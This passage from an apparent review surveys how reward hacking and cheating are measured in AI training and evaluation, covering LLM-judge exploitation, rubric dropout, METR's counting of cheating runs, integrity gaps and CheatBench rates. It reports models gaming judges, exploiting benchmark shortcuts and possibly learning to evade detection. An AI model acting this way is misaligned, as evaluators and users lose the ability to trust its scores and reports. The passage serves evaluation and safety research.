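The weak judge produced about seven times as many disputed credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric marking in general rather than a particular model's weaknesses. If so, the panel may make them too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents a case in which GPT-5.4, one of the three panel members, made the first error. The rubric required similar software tests to be merged into parameterised ones, and GPT-5.4 gave credit after finding some merged tests, although other repetitive tests remained.

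### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, a diagnostic that needs no panel. It compares how the policy answers a question with and without seeing the rubric.

For each of 300 prompts, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers. They then computed how probable the policy would find each answer with the rubric in view and without it. Writing $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ for the two average log-probabilities per token, the gap over $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each is

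$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

where $o_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$. The gap is normally negative, since the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If an answer averages −0.7 per token with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.3. As training teaches the policy to do unprompted what the rubric asks, the gap should shrink towards zero. If the policy is instead learning to fool the judge, its ordinary answers stop moving towards the ones it would write to satisfy the rubric, and the gap stalls or widens again.

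This works only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good. They were in the two weak-judge runs, where the panel gave them 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could read the rubric, and 0.25 when it could not.

Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. This is limited evidence, because both quantities rise early in any run that learns something. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because in every run the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint. Answer length does not explain the pattern, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

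Across three policy sizes in the weak medical setting, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 per cent in panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for stopping at the training reward's peak. The losses are small because the panel's reward declined only a little after its peak. The gap also does not identify which criteria have gone wrong, and if a policy could not follow the rubric even when reading it, it would give a poor target for comparison.

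### Reading two curves

A simpler check uses one stronger judge and follows two scores over time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps they graded answers to questions from outside the training set with both GPT-4o-mini and a "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much or more per token. They tracked four quantities:

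- the gold score, their best available estimate of quality;
- the gap between the training judge's score and the gold score;
- the overclaim fraction, meaning the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects;
- the full-rubric reward on training questions, which shows whether a remedy works merely by slowing the training down.

For criteria of equal weight, the gap is the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the gold judge accepts. The gap could therefore be zero even with many errors in both directions. Few errors cancelled out at step 600 of the ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini passed 87.7 per cent of the positive criteria, and the gold judge passed 48.7 per cent. The 39.0-point gap is the 41.5 per cent that only GPT-4o-mini passed minus the 2.5 per cent that only the gold judge passed.

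Yang and colleagues still draw no conclusion from the size of the gap. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also tries to detect when hacking begins, models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If the gold judge is stricter by a fixed amount, the gap includes that amount throughout training. The gap can also widen without hacking. If the gold judge passes half of what the training judge passes, a rise from 40 to 60 in the training judge's score corresponds to a rise from 20 to 30 in the gold score, and the gap grows from 20 to 30 although the answers improved by both measures. But a fixed bias cannot make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises.

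On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score and training judge's score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A gold judge whose bias changes as the answers change could also produce such a divergence, for instance by penalizing the style that the policy is adopting. Yang and colleagues concede this but point to problems in the answers that are visible without a judge. Late in the ordinary science run, every response hit the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

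Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and computes the reward from the remaining criteria. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because the training algorithm compares them with one another. A trick that satisfies the "well organised" criterion regardless of content is then rewarded only some of the time.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $\delta_k$ be 1 or 0 for meeting criterion $k$, minus the average for the group of answers. An answer's advantage over its group is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$. Dropping each criterion with probability $f$ shrinks the expected advantage by the same factor for every answer, and the algorithm's rescaling removes that factor. What remains is noise with variance

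$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

An advantage of 4 that comes from one criterion contributes 16 to the sum, while the same advantage spread evenly over four criteria contributes 4. Relying on a single criterion therefore makes the reward much noisier, which should slow the learning of tricks that exploit only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

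| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed peak scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. In the largest science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30 per cent dropout and 16.4 with 50 per cent. With dropout, the reward on training questions stayed within about 1.5 points of the ordinary run. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered.

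The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Almost every cell in the table is a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran 50 per cent dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and the gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the score without dropout. The two runs differ by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain in the table. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model are more convincing.

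The same doubt affects a variant, block dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each independently with probability one-half removes the requirement one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. Yang and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain comes from the later of two pairs of medical runs, in which block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

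### Sorting changes by direction

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) generalizes the comparison of two curves by classifying each prompt according to whether the training reward and an outside judge's score each went up or down between two checkpoints.

| Training reward | Outside judge | Abahana's label | Cases out of 1,920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
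| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| One changed, the other unchanged | | Mixed | 724 |

Abahana also uses a second outside judge. When the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, Abahana flags the change as "evaluator gaming", whatever its main label, because an improvement that appears in only one judge's scores may be specific to that judge.

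Checking each prompt separately can reveal losses that an average hides. In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no reward hacking at any checkpoint, but individual prompts did. The most aggressive setting, which had no KL penalty, had the highest share of reward hacking, at 14.5 per cent of changes.

The scheme is more persuasive than the data. Abahana used models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and only 64 prompts, with one score per judge for each answer and no human check. The counts in the first four rows are nearly equal, roughly as one would expect if the training reward and the judge's score moved independently. Many individual cases of "reward hacking" may therefore be noise. Evaluator gaming may also be noise, since it appeared in 45 per cent of comparisons between checkpoint averages but only 3.9 per cent of comparisons on single prompts. Averages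 seldom stay exactly the same, and with a tolerance close to zero, any tiny movement in opposite directions counts as gaming.

### When true success also rises

Abahana classifies a policy as being in stable alignment when its reward and true success both increase. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a robot policy that met this description while learning to do the wrong thing more often. They used the state of a physics simulator as their reference measure instead of a model. The simulator records exactly what the robot moved.

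The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its training reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight camera frames and the instruction whether the robot succeeded. Luo and colleagues also counted wrong-object failures, which were failed attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer. Before training, 17.2 per cent of simulated attempts were successes and 14.1 per cent were wrong-object failures. They later ran both the original and the trained policies on a physical arm, where the original policy had 10.8 per cent successes and 8.3 per cent wrong-object failures.

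| Change in percentage points after training on | Success, simulator | Wrong object, simulator | Success, physical robot | Wrong object, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +6.7 | +15.9 |
| The simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 | +7.5 | +2.5 |

Developers commonly make two checks before trusting such a reward, and Robometer passed both. Success rose during training, and the reward model could tell successes from failures. The probability that it scored a random success above a random failure was 0.850. But that figure is a weighted average:

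$$A_{\text{all failures}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, about 0.17. Robometer scored successes above wrong-object failures with a probability of only 0.539, barely better than chance. For the other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, the probability works out to about 0.91. Because these made up most of the failures, they hid Robometer's weakness on wrong-object failures.

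Training with a KL penalty explains why both outcomes grew. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty reweights the original policy's behaviour:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is one attempt, $\pi_0(\tau)$ its original probability, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. While the policy is still close to the original, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average of the attempts it competes with. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes scored higher than wrong-object failures, but both were far above the average, so training turned low-scoring failures into both.

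This rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, that share fell from 18 per cent to zero. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies of this kind, and seven of them were made before training.

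They also corrected the reward. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting place in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. In these images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. The last row of the table shows the result.

Success really did rise, so checking the success channel would not have exposed the fault, even with a perfect reference. Exposing it required a separate count of wrong-object failures. The pre-training check also depends on that count, and someone has to think of the failure before they can count it.

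### When the reference is also a model

Open-ended answers have no simulator state to check against, so the reference is usually another language model. That model may make the same mistakes as the training judge, in which case their agreement proves little.

Shared mistakes make the exploitation rate too low, because if the training judge and any panel member wrongly accept the same criterion, the panel no longer rejects it unanimously. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers direct evidence that a judge similar to the training judge can understate a decline in quality. In that study, a policy trained on medical rubrics got worse on physician-written criteria that were kept out of training. A judge from the training judge's model family measured a smaller decline than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an unrelated judge. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training,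 the related judge passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed.

A judge that is too strict raises the measured exploitation rate. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they require all three panel members to reject a credit, but this holds only if unanimous rejections are right, and they may not always be. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* reports that after a checking system called Gandalf was switched to GPT-5.4, it made about 78 fewer over-acceptances per pass, judged against human labels, but about 44 more over-rejections.

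Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's judgments with those of medical and scientific experts on roughly 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for passes and fails and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, in the range of agreement between human graders. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel.

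This last result weakens part of the main finding. With the strong judge, the panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of new credits. If the experts agree with the strong judge as often as with the panel, there is little reason to assume that the panel was right in those disputes. The finding about the weak judge is better supported, because the experts agreed with that judge less and its exploitation rate rose over time. A constant error in the panel could not cause that rise.

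Judge models from different companies still share errors, so a panel of three provides less evidence than three independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language-inference questions with 100 human annotations each. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges in unanimous agreement were worth about 3.5, and changing the model family did not eliminate the shared errors. If every pair of $n$ judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula values the panel at $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent votes. With that paper's average correlation of 0.24 between different models, a panel of three is worth about two.

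Unrelated judges can also disagree. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two outside judges compared whole answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3 per cent. Anyone using only one of them would have reached a confident verdict. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items ranged from 56 to 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

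*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that with enough training, a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B can learn to produce answers that stronger judges, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, wrongly favour. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong training judge and GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench. If GPT-4.1 wrongly favoured the policy's answers, its grades could have hidden a fall in quality. The steady HealthBench score in the strong-judge run is therefore weaker evidence that quality held than the late fall in the weak-judge run is that quality dropped.

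Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out failures that the panel shares with the training judges. Their expert labels cover answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not the long answers their own policies learned to write. Experts could mark a sample of the disputed credits from the last checkpoints to find out how many were false.

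## Counting a pass obtained by cheating as a failure

Graders of long tasks often check only the result. An automatic check accepts or rejects the agent's program or answer, and the evaluator records a pass or a failure. The evaluator can't subtract the false part of a single pass, as one can with a rise in reward, and so has to decide how to count the whole run. On the strictest view, a pass obtained by breaking the task's rules is a failure, even if the agent could have passed without breaking them.

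### One model, three time horizons

METR normally applies this rule when it tests new models. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

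METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time that people with the relevant skills typically need. It is not the time for which the model runs, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. To calculate it, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes, METR measures the model's success rate on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

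$$P(\text{success})=\text{logistic}\bigl(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\bigr)$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one-half.

| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
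| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The counting rule also determines whether Sol's estimate is below or far above that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder notes had earlier reached at least 16 hours.

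A small example shows how disputed runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a suite has tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and a model cleanly completes 80, 50 and 20 per cent of its runs on them. Another 24 per cent of the runs on 4-hour tasks and 47 per cent of those on 16-hour tasks are unearned passes. If the unearned passes count as failures, the curve crosses 50 per cent at 4 hours. If they count as successes, the three rates become 80, 74 and 67 per cent, and the curve falls so slowly that it does not reach 50 per cent until 256 hours, 16 times the length of the longest task. If they are dropped, the horizon is between 8 and 9 hours.

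METR's suite has the same weakness at the long end. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When METR dropped the cheating runs, several informative long tasks had no data left, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the measurement also needs hard tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the 12-hour estimate for it had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

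For these reasons, METR does not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

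In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators still have to decide how to count an unearned pass.

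### What each treatment assumes

The choice is easier to see with a plain pass rate. Take 100 runs with 40 clean passes, 15 unearned passes and 45 failures. Let $q$ be the share of the 15 unearned passes that the system would have passed anyway if the shortcut had not existed. Its honest pass rate would then have been

$$\frac{40+15q}{100}$$

Each treatment amounts to a guess about $q$.

| Treatment of the 15 unearned passes | Score | Implied value of $q$ |
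|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40/100 = 40% | 0: the system would have failed every one |
| Drop | 40/85 = 47% | 0.47: it would have done as well as on the other runs |
| Count as successes | 55/100 = 55% | 1: it would have passed every one |

Dropping the runs is fair only if the system cheats on a typical sample of tasks. A system that cheats mostly when it is stuck would have a lower $q$ on the dropped runs than on the rest. METR's data give some evidence of this, since the tasks that lost all their runs included several long ones.

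If unearned passes are dropped, a system can also raise its score by cheating more. Suppose it cheats successfully in 35 of the 45 runs that it now fails. Dropping all unearned passes then leaves 40 clean passes out of 50 runs, so the score rises from 47 to 80 per cent without any gain in skill. Under the strict rule, which counts unearned passes as failures, the score stays at 40 per cent. This is the main argument for the strict rule wherever scores affect training or sales.

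The system showed the intended skill in 40 runs out of 100, so reporting 40 per cent as a record of what happened requires no guess about $q$. Only a reader who takes 40 per cent as the most the system can do is assuming that $q$ is zero. Much of the case against the strict rule is an objection to reading the figure that way.

### How many passes are unearned

In 2026 researchers proposed several ways to report the problem alongside the score. One is the integrity gap, which Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) define in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* as the share of passes that are unearned. In the example above, it is 15 out of 55, or 27 per cent.

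Language-model judges examined 3,810 passing runs from 29 cohorts, each pairing one model with one benchmark. They treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it. They labelled an unearned pass a violation only if the evidence showed that the model knowingly chose to use a concrete way around the evaluation and that this was connected to the grade. The other unearned passes lacked evidence of deliberate cheating.

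This distinction matters because a weak grader can pass bad work from an honest agent. In one run, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. Luo, Luu and colleagues count the pass as unearned but not as a violation. Marking it as a failure corrects the grader's mistake without accusing the agent of cheating.

The largest gaps were on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. The last column below subtracts both kinds of unearned pass from the tasks passed and divides by all tasks attempted.

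| Model | Tasks passed | With a violation | Otherwise unearned | Passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66 of 70 | 22 | 0 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 of 70 | 39 | 0 | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 | 4 | 0 | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 | 2 | 29 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 | 71 | 2 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 | 0 | 4 | 88% |

Fable 5.1 does worse than Fable 5 on total passes, and Astra does slightly worse than Sol, but both newer models do far better than the ones they replaced when only clean passes count. GPT-5.1 Codex shows why the two kinds of unearned pass need separate columns. It has an integrity gap of 30 per cent, but the judges found a violation in only 2 of its 104 passes.

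The table does not establish how honest each model is. The researchers kept the network access and other settings of the original runs, which differed between cohorts, and they say a change of settings may have contributed to the fall in violations. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, while the other models had one, and a single bad pass was enough to mark a task as a violation. The perfect pass rates of the two older OpenAI models also suggest that the sample favoured tasks those models could pass. The gap was mostly smaller on the other benchmarks, and it was at most 5.4 per cent for every model on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use.

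In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report the clean-solve rate, the share of all tasks that a system passes with no sign of cheating (the 40 per cent in the example). They ran 22 models on 23 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in which the agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a vulnerable program. Each run received one of five labels: solved, passed with cheating, failed with cheating, failed, or timed out.

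With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5 per cent. Only 132 of these passes were clean, which gives a clean-solve rate of 26.1 per cent. The ratio of pass rate to clean-solve rate varied widely between models. It was 5 for GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles but only two cleanly, and about 1.3 for GPT-5.5. A leaderboard of raw pass rates would therefore rank some models in the wrong order as well as overstate their scores.

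### Taking the shortcut away

None of these counts reveals what a system would have done honestly. To find out, someone has to run it again without the shortcut. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use such comparisons to define a paired gap:

$$G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score obtained through the shortcut, and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. For runs that either pass or fail, the average gap over the unearned passes is $1-q$. If rerunning the 15 unearned passes in the example without the shortcut produced 6 passes, $q$ would be 0.4 and the average gap would be 0.6. The corrected pass rate would be 46 per cent, between the strict rate of 40 per cent and the lenient rate of 55 per cent.

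Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They call a score misleading only with evidence that the benchmark exposed something it should have withheld, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. In their paired comparisons, the gap between the scores with and without the shortcut ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. A gap of 1.00 means the whole score came from the shortcut, so counting the pass as a failure is correct. If the run with the shortcut earned full marks and the gap was 0.45, the honest score would have been 0.55, and a mark of zero would be too harsh.

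These figures describe only the cases that had a comparison score, which can come from a rerun, a version of the task without the shortcut, or a defensible honest baseline. Without one of these, the gap cannot be calculated. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 0.45 or more from every suspicious pass on a benchmark.

Repaired tasks give more evidence that $q$ varies. Luo, Luu and colleagues removed the shortcuts from three tasks and reran agents on them. On one software task, new runs still passed without the shortcut. On a robot-modelling task, three models had earned credit through a shortcut, but only one of nine new attempts succeeded after the repair. The strict rule would have understated ability on the first task and been nearly right on the second.

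Kouremetis and colleagues left the shortcuts in place but told the models not to use them. The standard instruction was to solve the puzzles legitimately, and the severe one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solves | 132 of 506 (26.1%) | 174 of 483 (36.0%) | 174 of 506 (34.4%) |
| Passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
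| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

The middle column has fewer runs because the researchers excluded one model that hardly acted under that instruction. From the first column to the last, passes with cheating fell by 67, from 78 to 11, and clean solves rose by 42, from 132 to 174. We can estimate $q$, the share of puzzles passed by cheating that the models could have solved honestly, if we assume that the instruction changed only how often the models cheated and that every new clean solve replaced a pass with cheating. Then $132+78q=174+11q$, so $q$ is about 0.63.

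The estimate is rough. Some of the new clean solves may have come from runs in which a model had tried to cheat and failed, which would make $q$ lower. The severe instruction may have deterred legitimate work, which would make $q$ higher. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction, so chance also affects the estimate.

The strict rule can greatly understate a model's ability, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. With no instruction, the model passed 19 of the 23 puzzles but only 8 cleanly, a clean-solve rate of 35 per cent. Under the standard instruction, it solved 20, all cleanly.

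This underestimate does little harm in a ranking, where a developer can fix the behaviour and ask for another test. It is more serious in a safety evaluation, which has to establish whether a system could do something dangerous. A system that cheats because cheating is easier may do the work properly when no shortcut is available. On offensive security tasks, cheating may require some of the skills being tested. A safety evaluator therefore has reason to report the lenient figure as well, or to remove the shortcut and rerun the test.

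### Attempts to cheat

Another approach measures the tendency to cheat, regardless of whether the run passed. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. In most of them, the setting makes clear that the user expects honest work, the environment contains a planted opportunity to cheat, and the researchers define in advance which action counts as taking it. An attempt counts even if it fails, but merely coming across the opportunity does not.

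Across nine agents, the overall rate ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. This rate averages the ten categories equally, so it does not show how much they differ. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories and 62 per cent in mathematical research, which accounts for more than half of its overall rate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same overall rates, 46 and 47 per cent, but in a drawing competition Fable 5.1 cheated in 90 per cent of episodes and Astra in none.

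The software category agrees well with the audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Astra scored zero in both, while Fable 5.1 scored 10 per cent on CheatBench and had violations on 11 per cent of the tasks it passed in the audit. But Astra cheated in every episode of a category of tedious calculations, so clean results on one benchmark are weak evidence about another. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

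A later comparison found lower rates for some of the same models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The CheatBench rates for these models are 11, 78 and 75 per cent respectively. Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest rate of the three in both tests, but Gemini's rate is higher than Grok's in Gray Swan's results and slightly lower in CheatBench.

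CheatBench cannot replace the strict rule, because its results do not show how many passes to remove from another benchmark. But it also detects failed attempts to cheat, which the rule misses because they already count as failures. An agent's user would probably want to know about these attempts.

### Passes that are only lucky

Evaluators who look at how an agent passed will also find bad work that broke no rule. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix bugs in real software. They call a pass lucky if the agent reached a working fix through a poor process, such as undoing its own progress, retrying blindly or never checking the result.

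They first label each step of a run as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. For each task, they then merge several passing runs into a map of routes that worked, leaving out the run they want to score. A run can earn up to 100 points, with 10 for passing and the rest for qualities such as covering a known route and going through the stages in a sensible order. They call a passing run lucky if it scores below 47, ideal if it scores at least 70, and solid otherwise.

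Of 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks, 122 were lucky (10.7 per cent), 785 solid and 229 ideal. The lucky share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent across eight models. Ranking the models by process quality instead of pass rate moved some by as many as five places.

Lucky passes deserve more credit than unearned ones, because the submitted fix passes the tests and the agent did the work itself. If chance played a large part, the agent will fail on other attempts at the same task, and an average over many attempts already includes those failures. Also counting the lucky passes as failures would penalise bad luck without crediting good luck. In the running example, if 4 of the 40 clean passes were lucky, the score would drop to 36 per cent, although the system had produced 40 working solutions without cheating.

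The "lucky pass" label is also less certain than a finding of cheating. The map consists of routes that other runs took, so a sound but unusual approach can score badly. Sahoo and colleagues took the cut-off of 47 from the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, but they chose it for one version of their score and applied it to another. A lucky pass is roughly a pass that resembles a failure, which justifies inspecting it but not voiding it.

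The distinction is still useful for other purposes. Developers often train new models on successful runs, and Sahoo and colleagues point out that filtering by passes alone treats chaotic and orderly runs as equally good examples. Process also matters when an agent's actions are expensive or irreversible, because blind retries can do damage before one works. An evaluation can report process quality separately for these uses, without changing the pass rate.

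An exception is a task whose instructions specify the process. If the user asks the agent to run the tests before submitting and the agent skips them, its pass is unearned rather than lucky, even if the fix works, because it broke a rule.

### Dependence on wording and detection

The wording of a task affects the strict score by changing both what counts as cheating and how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues give the example of a request to prove a theorem, where consulting an existing proof may be acceptable in ordinary work but not in an interview meant to test the candidate. When they replicated a chess task, cheating fell sharply after they changed the instruction from beating the best chess programs to demonstrating ability against other players.

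In the baseline condition of *Every Model Cheats*, the instructions did not mention cheating, and the models were free to use all their tools. The researchers still counted some uses of those tools as cheating, on the reasonable view that a puzzle is meant to test whether the system can solve it. A critic could object that the models broke no stated rule. Even so, their passes may be worthless as evidence of skill. Shao and colleagues treat such cases this way, holding that an agent can comply fully with the rules and still invalidate the measurement.

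Explicit rules do not remove the difficulty. With the standard instruction, the average clean-solve rate rose by about ten points although the models had not changed. Stricter instructions also do not always reduce cheating. In a shorter account of the study, Kouremetis (2026) reports that cheating increased in four models. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat in 30 per cent of runs with no instruction, 70 per cent with the standard one and none with the severe one. Its clean solves under those conditions were 7, 3 and 9 respectively. A strict score therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so two laboratories that use different instructions cannot compare their scores directly.

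The definition of a cheating pass varies too. Kouremetis and colleagues void a pass if the run contains any sign of cheating, even if the agent abandoned the attempt and then solved the puzzle properly. Shao and colleagues would keep that pass because it did not result from the cheating. Voiding such passes discourages attempts to cheat, while keeping them gives a better estimate of skill. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in about 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1 per cent of passes. They attribute the difference partly to their broader definition and partly to their baseline, which had no instruction against cheating.

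Finally, the rule can void only the cheating that someone detects. If the evaluators in the example miss 5 of the 15 unearned passes, the strict score is 45 per cent instead of 40. If they catch all 15 but wrongly accuse 5 honest runs, the score is 35 per cent. Detection errors can have a much larger effect on METR's time horizon, because a few long tasks carry so much weight.

The rule also gives developers a reason to reduce detected cheating, which they can do by making models more honest or by making cheating harder to detect. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the number of voided passes is therefore good news only if evaluators are still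 able to detect cheating as well as before.

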